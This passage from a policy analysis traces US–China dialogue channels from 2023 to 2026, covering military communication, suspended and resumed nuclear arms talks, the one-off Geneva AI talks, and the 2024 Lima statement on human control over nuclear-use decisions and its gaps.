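Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore some of the contacts that China had cancelled after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. "That's been cut off. That's been worrisome," Biden said afterwards, according to a report in Macau Daily Times. Choi reports in *China confirms it is working with US to restore military communication channels* that China's defence ministry confirmed it was working to restore the contacts "on the basis of equality and respect", and in the same briefing warned against American military activity near China's shores.

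Austin met China's next defence minister, Dong Jun, in Singapore in May 2024. Teng and Abbugao (2024) describe this as the two defence chiefs' first substantive meeting in person in 18 months. Austin said calls between commanders would resume, and Admiral Samuel Paparo of the US Indo-Pacific Command held one with the head of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command that September.

In November 2024, soon after contact was restored, Dong refused to see Austin at a regional meeting in Laos, and China's defence ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. It was the first such breakdown in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). The two militaries still held their annual MMCA conference that month. Meetings of naval officers may be easier to keep because few people would notice if one were cancelled, while a minister's refusal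 makes headlines.

Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, met Dong in Malaysia in the autumn of 2025, and they agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Politico, quoted in The Watch, judged at the time that the earlier talks had not produced a reliable crisis link at any level.

In July 2026 a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, told guests at the Chinese embassy that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026). He was speaking at an anniversary party for the Chinese army, where criticism would have been out of place, but working-level meetings support his claim. Naval officers met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). China's senior officers were less forthcoming. During the Hawaii talks, Beijing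 sent a professor from its National Defence University to the annual conference in Singapore, which its defence ministers used to attend.

The September 2026 summit produced a promise to speed this work up. The Chinese text, China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), commits the militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The promise comes after the eight numbered items, one of which covers the AI dialogue and the AI incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says the Chinese statement gives few details.

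The crisis working group then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the delegations were led by a Pentagon principal director and a senior colonel who is deputy director of a PLA bureau. The two sides discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Officials at that level can design a procedure, but in a crisis they would have to wait for instructions.

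The memorandum is taking longer than the September wording suggested. Dmitry Tserkovny (2026), of the Russian magazine Profil, cites a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration were holding up the talks, which the two sides hoped to finish before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They met there on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The Global Times survey of military contacts, published the next day, mentions no signed memorandum. Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026) reports that Hegseth and Paparo may visit China soon, and that Paparo's trip would be the first there by a top American Pacific commander since 2015. Asked about the reports, China's defence ministry said only that the two sides were coordinating on dialogues at different levels (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues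 with U.S.* (2026)).

The regular meetings have survived at least one serious quarrel. In December 2025 Washington announced about $11 billion of arms sales to Taiwan, and Chinese forces rehearsed a blockade of the island that same month. The naval talks in Hawaii still took place five months later. However, both presidents wanted good relations in 2026, and holding the talks did not require anyone to answer an urgent call. Only another collision, or something as sudden, would test whether anyone would.

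## Nuclear arms talks, 2023–2026: suspended over Taiwan

In July 2024, China announced that it would not discuss another round of nuclear arms talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Such sales did not stop the naval meetings of 2026. Officials had met only once for the nuclear talks, in November 2023. If Taiwan was the real reason for halting them, this was linkage. However, China had already turned down a second meeting by May 2024, when its embassy gave a different reason, so Taiwan may have been an excuse for leaving talks that China had never much wanted.

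### An offer without preconditions

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the American offer on 2 June 2023 in a speech to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. He said the United States would hold arms control talks with Russia and with China "without preconditions" (Sullivan, 2023, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Neither would have to settle its other quarrels with Washington first.

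Sullivan argued that rivals had for decades managed to "compartmentalize" nuclear stability even when they could cooperate on little else, and called this the bedrock of nuclear security. He complained that China had shown no willingness to do the same. China would not disclose the size of its forces or give notice of missile launches, although it was on course to have as many as 1,500 warheads by 2035.

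Sullivan's account of the history was too simple, because Washington had followed the rule he was asking China to follow only some of the time. Johnson had put off strategic arms talks because of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, and Nixon had tied them to Vietnam. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the Biden administration had broken off a dialogue on strategic stability with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine.

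The offer let China attend talks without conceding anything beforehand, but Washington wanted to use them to learn what China was building. Sullivan added that the limits America could accept after 2026, when its last nuclear treaty with Russia ran out, would depend on the size of China's build-up. Chinese officials could reasonably take this as a request to disclose their arsenal and then accept limits on it.

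### One meeting

Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department at China's foreign ministry, met US Assistant Secretary of State Mallory Stewart in Washington for arms control talks on 6 November 2023. The two governments had last held such talks in 2018, according to *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023).

The two governments' summaries barely overlap. The State Department said it had stressed the need for Chinese nuclear transparency and practical steps to reduce risks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and outer space among the topics, but not China's own arsenal. The Chinese side also asked for respect for "sovereignty, security and development interests", a phrase that for Beijing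 includes Taiwan.

The Biden administration's proposals were modest. According to a State Department spokesperson cited in *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (Hammer, 2024), they were better crisis communications, notice before test launches of strategic ballistic missiles, and efforts to lower tensions in space.

China did not take them up. The day after the meeting, a senior American official called it constructive because it had happened at all, but not "substantive", a word that "implies more of a back-and-forth than occurred" (Reuters' *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*). Sun's delegation had not responded on China's nuclear doctrine, policies or budget. The official also hesitated to conclude that Beijing was now ready to discuss arms control separately from other disputes. Nine days after the meeting, Biden and Xi agreed that consultations on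 arms control should continue, but their officials never fixed a date.

Stewart said the following April that China had not accepted even launch notifications, although it already had such an agreement with Russia. China had proposed a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. In the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Stewart offered to discuss that treaty alongside the American ideas, but asked how such a promise could fit with the weapons China was developing. A deal combining the two proposals was conceivable, but the governments never met again to explore one.

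China declined to give Washington the missile-test warnings it gave Moscow, even though such warnings take little effort and could prevent a catastrophic misunderstanding. This is some evidence against the idea that small, mutually useful arrangements are the easiest to insulate.

### "Hold off discussion"

On 17 July 2024, a reporter from China News Service, a state agency, asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about American complaints that China was refusing a new round of talks. Spokesperson Lin Jian said that continued arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere for continuing the arms control consultations", so China had decided to "hold off discussion with the US on a new round". He said China remained willing to communicate, but the United States "must respect China's core interests and create necessary conditions for dialogue" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson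 Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024).

The state newspaper China Daily used a stronger word, "suspend", in *Arms control consultations with US halted* (Wang, 2024). The ministry's wording was more exact, because there was no second round to suspend. The talks had lapsed eight months earlier, and Lin was now giving a reason. His condition for resuming them was as vague as the one Beijing set for climate talks in 2022.

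State Department spokesman Matthew Miller replied that China had chosen "to follow Russia’s lead" in holding that arms control could not proceed while other disputes continued, according to VOA's *PRC Suspends Nuclear Arms Talks With the United States*. He said this raised the risk of an arms race, and that Washington would keep strengthening its partners' defences.

### Taiwan or the arsenal?

The order of events helps in judging China's explanation. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the main American decisions on arms for Taiwan, which are shown here beside the state of the talks.

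| Date | Arms for Taiwan | Nuclear talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | Washington offers military financing for the first time: $80 million | |
| November 2023 | | Stewart and Sun meet |
| December 2023 | $300 million in military electronics and support | |
| February 2024 | A further $75 million in electronics and support | |
| April 2024 | Congress provides $2 billion in military financing | Stewart says China has not taken up American proposals |
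| 1 May 2024 | | Semafor reports that China has declined a second meeting |
| June 2024 | $300 million in aircraft parts, then $360 million in drones and loitering munitions | |
| July 2024 | | China announces the halt |

The sales give Lin's explanation some support. They continued throughout the period, and the two in June came just before the announcement. In the same briefing, Lin denounced American chip restrictions and announced visa restrictions on US officials in a dispute over human rights, but he connected only the sales to the nuclear talks.

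Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks Lin meant more than Taiwan when he spoke of the political atmosphere. Kulacki's *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (2024) also points to American tariffs, technology restrictions and military activity near China. Part of his evidence comes from an unofficial meeting held in Shanghai four months after the official one, with a Chinese team led by a former director of the country's nuclear weapons laboratory. One Chinese veteran of these exchanges told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" and blamed Washington for the coming arms race. Senior officials received a summary of the Chinese experts' opinions, which Kulacki thinks very likely influenced the decision to suspend the talks. He is inferring this, since outsiders cannot observe how Beijing makes such decisions.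 But China's launch-notification agreement with Russia fits his reading, because it shows that Beijing can accept such an arrangement with a government it trusts more.

There is stronger evidence that China was already reluctant to discuss its arsenal. In August 2023 Washington offered Taiwan money through a programme it normally uses for sovereign states, which touched on the issue Beijing cares about most. Sun still came to Washington in November, before any of the later sales, but his delegation did not answer the American questions. The following spring, Hammer asked the Chinese embassy about the refusal. In the remarks Hammer quotes, the embassy's spokesman, Liu Pengyu, did not mention Taiwan. He told Washington to stop its "megaphone diplomacy" and said that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them first.

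China had a serious reason to be reluctant. In late 2023 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 warheads, while the United States had a stockpile of about 3,700. A country with far fewer weapons may rely on its rival not knowing exactly how many it has or where they are, since that uncertainty makes a disarming first strike riskier. American officials saw the same secrecy as a reason to prepare for the worst.

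On balance, China's reluctance to hold the talks better explains why it turned down a second meeting, while Taiwan better explains why it announced the decision as a protest. The two reasons reinforce each other, because a government that gains little from talks can suspend them in anger without losing much. Beijing could come to see AI talks the same way if they consisted mainly of American questions about Chinese systems. China was still willing to address some nuclear subjects. Four months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

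Miller's comparison with Russia was only partly right. Vladimir Putin had suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, early in 2023. The Kremlin's spokesman at first called Sullivan's offer "important and positive" (Bugos, 2023, *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*), but Moscow then refused to separate arms control from the war in Ukraine. Russia still promised to keep to the treaty's central limits, and Sullivan said the United States would do the same as long as Russia did. A signed agreement could therefore keep restraining both arsenals after cooperation under it had broken down, but Washington and Beijing had no comparable agreement. Moscow's position also softened. When New START expired in February 2026, with the war still under way, the Kremlin said both sides wanted new talks quickly (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026, *Trump administration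 accuses China of secret nuclear tests*).

### Quiet meetings in 2026

American and Chinese officials resumed talks on nuclear weapons during a new dispute. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. He was speaking at the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed forum in Geneva. Beijing denies the accusation. An American delegation was due to meet the Chinese delegation in Geneva less than three weeks after the speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026).

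State Department officials say they have since held mid-level talks on testing and on China's forces. Kimball (2026) reports that these take place on the margins of meetings of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. This gives the talks some protection, because a government that never announced a bilateral round has nothing to cancel in public. It also makes them hard to assess. In October CNN reported that China had suggested reciprocal visits to nuclear laboratories (CNA, *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that three days later senior Chinese officials denied having proposed them.

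Even if nuclear talks are kept separate from Taiwan and trade, a dispute over nuclear testing itself can threaten them. The same article reports that on 8 October, while the five powers were consulting in New York, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw repeated the testing accusation at a public event there, in a presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational".

### The promise in Shenzhen

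Trump has wanted nuclear talks with both China and Russia since his first term. Before his May 2026 visit to Beijing, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) predicted that the subject would not come up. Trump said afterwards that he had raised a three-way cap on warheads and that Xi had been receptive, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). The White House said he argued for three-way negotiations again at a summit in September, but the Chinese summary did not mention them.

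On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised that their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no date and no limits on weapons. The promise is in the last of four points, after UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

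The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the result "woefully insufficient". The five recognised nuclear powers made a stronger statement in 2022, which named a world free of nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. They have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

In remarks published before the meeting, Xi did not repeat the familiar demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate. But that same morning, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. If his account is accurate, Beijing still wants American cuts but has begun to propose specific terms, which is more than it offered Stewart.

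### What changed

The agenda has moved towards China's preferences. In 2023 Washington asked about Chinese doctrine, budgets and warheads. The Shenzhen promise covers only risk reduction and proliferation, which is much closer to the topics in the Chinese summary of Sun's visit. China can therefore join the dialogue without agreeing to reveal or limit anything.

The American president has also changed, and so has the treatment of Taiwan. In May 2026 Trump said he was holding an arms package for the island "in abeyance" and called it "a very good negotiating chip", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The package was worth about $14 billion. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had insisted a day earlier that policy on Taiwan was unchanged.

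The better relationship probably matters most. The December 2025 arms package for Taiwan was worth roughly thirty times the drone package that preceded Lin's statement, yet officials were still due to meet in Geneva two months later. Trump had not yet said he was holding anything back. Both governments were preparing for his visit to Beijing, and neither had much reason to spoil it over a low-level meeting. By November Xi was telling Trump that relations were "generally stable and improved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026).

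A large arms sale to Taiwan during the new dialogue would be a harder test, because Beijing could give the same reason for leaving that it gave in July 2024. Trump could avoid that test by continuing to withhold weapons, but the nuclear talks would then depend on Taiwan even more than before.

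## The Geneva talks of May 2024: one meeting and no second

The first official US–China talks on AI also stopped after one meeting, but neither government appears to have announced that they were over. In July 2024 Beijing blamed arms sales to Taiwan for halting the nuclear talks. Six weeks later it agreed to a second round on AI, which never took place. Neither government had to explain the end of talks it hadn't cancelled, so most of the explanations come from outsiders.

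### From Woodside to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to the talks at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and make the technology safer. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) described only an agreement to hold government talks on AI, without mentioning risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment found the official Chinese statement vaguer than the American one and said the form and substance of the talks remained unclear. Washington therefore started with a narrower subject than the one Beijing had publicly accepted.

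Sullivan and Wang Yi met in Bangkok in January 2024 and set the launch of the AI talks for the spring. Days later, Sullivan said in a Washington talk, published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, that the administration was "definitely not interested in dialogue just for dialogue's sake". He also told the audience to expect further updates to the chip controls, which Washington had introduced in October 2022 and revised a year later, so the Americans were openly planning the AI talks and the next restrictions at the same time. In April, Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing to hold the first meeting.

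American officials then tried to limit the agenda. On a press call on 10 May, one said the meeting's goals were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety" and that it would not aim at any particular deliverables, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). In a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, an official ruled out technical collaboration, joint frontier research and any negotiation over American "technology protection policies", which were China's main grievance. But the same official said the talks would let Washington directly raise its own complaint that China's rapid deployment of AI often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

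### Who came

The delegations met on 14 May for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). The list below combines the White House's account with the Chinese account in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chairs | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology | Yang Tao, director-general of the Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs |
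| Agencies | National Security Council, State Department, Commerce Department | Foreign Ministry; Ministry of Science and Technology; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; National Development and Reform Commission (the state planner); Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator); the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office |

Chhabra and Center worked on technology and security, while Yang handled relations with the United States and its region. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles international negotiations on AI governance, but Beijing did not give it the lead. The newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author had taken part in expert discussions between the two countries, concluded that China saw the meeting mainly as part of US–China relations, much like the climate talks, with AI safety second. That seems right about the leadership, and an official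 responsible for the whole relationship would naturally bring up chips.

Alongside its diplomats, China sent officials from its internet regulator and its science and industry ministries, which all deal with AI at home. The American team included the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. Chinese officials who wanted to protest about the controls could therefore do so directly to the responsible agency, even though the Americans had said they would not negotiate. Neither government listed its defence ministry.

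### Two accounts of one meeting

The two governments published separate summaries and no joint text. The comparison below uses the White House summary and Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese one.

| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | in-depth, professional and constructive |
| Main subjects | each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of mutual concern" |
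| Benefits | sustainable development in developed and developing countries | measures to make AI serve economic and social development |
| Principles | AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | AI should be people-centred, beneficial, safe and fair |
| International rules | build more "global consensus" | a leading role for the UN, and widely accepted standards |
| Complaint | misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) | American "restrictions and pressure" in AI |
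| Common ground | none stated | both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks |
| What next | keep lines of communication open | carry out what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

Both governments said they discussed AI's risks, what each was doing about them, and AI's benefits for development. They differed over who should write international rules. China wanted the UN to lead, and Keaten and Chan (2024) point out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that this could sideline the United States. The American summary does not mention the UN.

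Each government published its own complaint but not the other's. Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council spokesperson, did not explain what misuse she meant. Geopolitechs guessed that her concerns were surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought the administration raised them partly for American voters in an election year. The press call before the meeting suggests that the concerns also included military uses.

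Geopolitechs and Global Times both say in English that the two sides discussed issues of "mutual concern", but the Chinese original is closer to "other issues of concern to each side", which doesn't require the concern to be shared. On that wording, a protest about chips was part of the agreed business of the meeting.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that, along with its protest, the Chinese side sought to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfers and proposed joint research and development projects. Washington had ruled out both four days earlier. The dispute was also getting worse, as Reuters had just reported that the administration was considering limits on China's access to the most advanced American AI models as well as to chips. The technology dispute was therefore part of the AI talks from the first day, when Chinese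 officials complained about the restrictions and American officials complained about what China did with AI.

The two governments' summaries probably make the meeting look more quarrelsome than it was, because governments write them partly to show their own public that they stood firm. Neither summary mentions nuclear weapons, but The Japan Times reports that officials from both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from triggering a nuclear war.

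### What was meant to protect the talks

The talks had a mandate from both presidents, took place in a neutral city, covered a narrow subject and carried no promise of an agreement. Each of these conditions helped make the first meeting happen but did little to bring about a second.

The mandate was the strongest of these. Beijing could hardly refuse a meeting that Xi had personally agreed to, and both governments cited the presidents' decision in their summaries. But the Woodside text did not set a number of meetings or a timetable, and Biden would leave office in January 2025.

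Meeting in Geneva meant that neither side had to host the other, but it did not separate AI from the dispute over chips, which the delegations brought with them. The United States wanted to keep the talks to a narrow subject, and China had not clearly accepted that limit, as its account of the meeting shows.

Promising no agreement made the meeting easier to attend when relations were tense, because it could not fail in public. But it also left the officials with no joint text to carry out, no working group and no date for a second meeting. The climate envoys who met at Sunnylands the previous November had at least agreed to put a working group into operation, which gave officials on both sides a reason to call each other afterwards.

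### A second round "at an appropriate time"

American officials had presented Geneva as the first in a series of talks, according to Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024). Neither government's summary mentioned a second meeting. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*, said the real test of the talks would be whether they continued.

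For a few months it looked as if the two governments would meet again. On 6 June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said Washington was interested in continuing the talks. He suggested that the two governments could exchange information on how they were aligning advanced AI systems with human values.

The firmest commitment came in late August, when Sullivan visited Beijing. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), he and Wang Yi agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. Sullivan was a little more specific the day after the meetings ended, when he spoke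 of "work towards another round" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024).

The two men reached this understanding while disagreeing about much else. Wang told Sullivan that the United States must stop arming Taiwan and end its "suppression" of China in trade and technology. Sullivan defended the chip controls, and BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024) describes American officials as satisfied that the restrictions were working. Beijing had just halted the nuclear talks, citing Taiwan, but did not treat the AI talks the same way. This is some evidence that Beijing was willing to keep AI separate from Taiwan, though not strong evidence, because agreeing to meet "at an appropriate time" required no concession.

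Wang and Sullivan also agreed on a call between regional military commanders, which appears in the same sentence of the Chinese account. That call took place in September. A call is easier to arrange than a meeting of two large delegations, but the Americans also seem to have wanted it more than a second AI meeting. When a Chinese reporter asked Sullivan what he hoped to achieve before the administration ended in January, he named counternarcotics and military communication but did not mention the AI talks.

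The second round had not taken place when Biden left office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written two years after Geneva, reports that neither the channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of administration.

### Why nobody reconvened them

Chip controls more likely reduced the chances of a second meeting by making the talks less valuable to China than by prompting it to withdraw in protest. Chinese officials had asked for relief from the controls, Washington had refused in advance to discuss it, and they could expect the same answer at a second meeting. They did protest about the controls in Geneva and again in August, but Washington had imposed the main ones before Woodside, and China came to Geneva anyway. In the August account, Beijing demanded an end to the restrictions but did not make its agreement to a second round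 depend on that. When it stopped another channel in protest in July, it said so publicly.

Manoj Harjani of RSIS had expected such trouble and doubted that AI talks could be fully compartmentalised. A week after Geneva he wrote that the two governments would have to manage both "related and unrelated derailers". He expected export controls to remain a sore point in future talks. Export controls are a related derailer because they restrict the technology under discussion, and a promise to ignore quarrels over Taiwan would not have removed them. Harjani also warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, but no further meeting was scheduled when Trump took office.

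The election gave both sides a reason to wait. Sullivan said in Beijing that Chinese leaders, like Washington, recognised elections and transitions as sensitive periods. China also doubted what American officials could deliver on AI. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese government and Chinese companies had little confidence in American regulation, because Congress had passed no law and the future of Biden's executive order on AI was uncertain before the vote. Still, nearly six months passed between Geneva and election day, and the two governments finished their leaders' statement on AI and nuclear weapons shortly after the vote, so the election and transition did not prevent all work on AI. The change of government better explains the lack of talks in 2025 than the failure to hold a second meeting in 2024.

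Analysts also blame the delegations, but they disagree about what was wrong with them. MacCarthy and Schonander share the Carnegie Endowment's view that American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. They add that the discussion turned to politics and trade as a result. According to the Asia Society paper, generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the channel, and technical expertise was "sorely lacking". The official summaries can't settle the disagreement, because they name the chairs and the agencies but not the other participants. They do show that the chairs had different kinds of jobs. Nothing in them supports MacCarthy and Schonander's claim that the meeting focused on military applications.

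Either government could have sent different people to the next meeting, so a mismatch could explain a disappointing first meeting but not the lack of a second. The Asia Society paper argues more convincingly that no agency on either side had both the technical knowledge and the authority to keep the talks going once the leaders had endorsed them. The US government's AI testing institute survived the change of government under a new name, while Center's post did not, so some contact might have continued if the institute had been China's regular counterpart. That is doubtful, though, because the same change of government also ended the climate talks, which had a working group and years of joint work behind them.

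The two sides may also have had too little to discuss. Geopolitechs called Geneva a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", which Sullivan had said he did not want. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but writes that both sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He was in a position to know, because as national security adviser he was Chhabra's superior, but he also has an interest in presenting Geneva as a useful beginning. His essay does not explain why there was no second round.

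If Sullivan is right, the officials had risks left to discuss but disagreed about what the talks were for. Geopolitechs found the same disagreement among experts in the months around the meeting. Americans wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks from AI seriously, while most of the Chinese were more concerned about their country's right to develop AI and how far American controls would go. A second meeting would have told Washington more about China's view of those risks, but very little of what Beijing wanted to know about the controls or its right to develop AI. That probably made the talks easy to postpone in 2024, when Beijing had no pressing reason to propose a date and the Biden administration was spending its last months on drugs and military contacts. By the following year, the American officials who had promised to work towards another round were out of government.

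## Human control of nuclear weapons: the November 2024 statement and its successor

The Biden administration did reach one understanding with Beijing on AI before leaving office. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. China had never made this statement before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). It made the statement four months after halting the nuclear arms talks, at a meeting where Xi used his opening remarks to attack American export controls.

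### One sentence, three versions

The presidents did not sign a joint text. The White House published its own summary, and China published two on 17 November. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs first released *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). A spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed less than four hours later.

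| | White House | First Chinese text | Second Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need" | "stressed the need" | "affirmed the need" |
| Risks of AI systems | address them and improve AI safety | not mentioned | deal with them and make AI safer |
| Military AI | develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | not mentioned | adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" |

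The first Chinese text left the nuclear line to the last sentence of its main body, which the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought might reflect reluctance. But that text puts all the joint points near the end, after Xi's own remarks. The second text, out by lunchtime, adopts almost all of the American wording, so any reluctance in Beijing was brief.

No version of the sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI. It concerns AI only because it appears in a passage about AI. Journalists have inferred the rest, and have sometimes overstated the commitment. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The presidents promised much less, and as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, the declaration was not a formal agreement.

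### What the words leave out

The sentence covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon. It does not cover advice on targets, what happens to an order after it is given, or early warning, where an AI system may read the satellite and radar data and report an attack. An AI system could also direct a conventional strike, even on the other country's nuclear forces, subject only to the vaguer promise to be prudent. The presidents did not define "human control" or agree on any way to check it.

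Verifying compliance would be hard even if both countries wanted it. Missiles and warheads have signatures that the other side can detect, as Sullivan has written, but algorithms are harder to count and assess. An inspector who saw an officer at a console would still not know how much that officer decides.

Militaries mostly want AI for tasks the sentence does not cover. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to build AI tools into their nuclear command-and-control systems. They hope to process more information faster and gain what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage".

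Washington's own rule is broader than the one it agreed with Beijing. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This covers the warning that comes before the decision and the actions that follow it.

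### Six minutes to decide

Suppose an AI system tells a commander with authority to launch that enemy missiles will land in six minutes, and the commander believes it and launches. The six-minute figure is invented, but some militaries plan for launch-on-warning, which means firing before the other side's missiles arrive. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that this can leave only minutes.

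On a plain reading, this does not break the Lima statement, because a person made the decision. That holds even if the alarm was false or the commander could not check it. But the same decision might well break the American rule of 2022 if no human analyst had reviewed the alarm before it reached the commander.

The presidents did not say that human control requires more than a person approving a machine's conclusion. Such a requirement would be reasonable, but without it, a government that had just launched nuclear weapons could claim that having a person press the button was enough.

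A human in the loop is least likely to stop a mistaken launch when relations are at their worst, because a commander who already thinks an attack is likely has more reason to believe a false alarm. In an invented example, the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and the warning system catches nearly every real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. About ten alarms in every eleven are then false, and a commander who knows this should wait. If a standoff over Taiwan raises the daily chance of a real attack to one in a thousand, about 99 alarms in 100 are real, and the commander has good reason to believe any alarm, including a false one. A real system would probably also give more false alarms in a crisis, with more aircraft and missiles moving about, so the commander could not be sure how far to trust it.

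Automatic retaliation is harder to classify. A leader might switch on a system that launches by itself if the capital is destroyed. The leader would have made a decision, but hours earlier and without knowing what would follow. The Lima wording does not make clear whether that counts as human control over the decision.

### Seventeen months of asking

Sullivan first proposed something like this in public in a June 2023 speech, where he also offered China nuclear talks without preconditions. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, the White House wanted a global accord barring AI from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop.

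The first attempt to get China's agreement failed at the Woodside summit in November 2023. News reports beforehand said Washington wanted a commitment to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear command and control, or at least formal discussions on the subject. It got neither, and Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi.

Other countries besides China also hesitated. Washington had included a similar commitment in its February 2023 declaration on the military use of AI, which it wanted other states to endorse. It removed the commitment from the November 2023 version so that the line would not become a "stumbling block", a State Department official explained at the UN.

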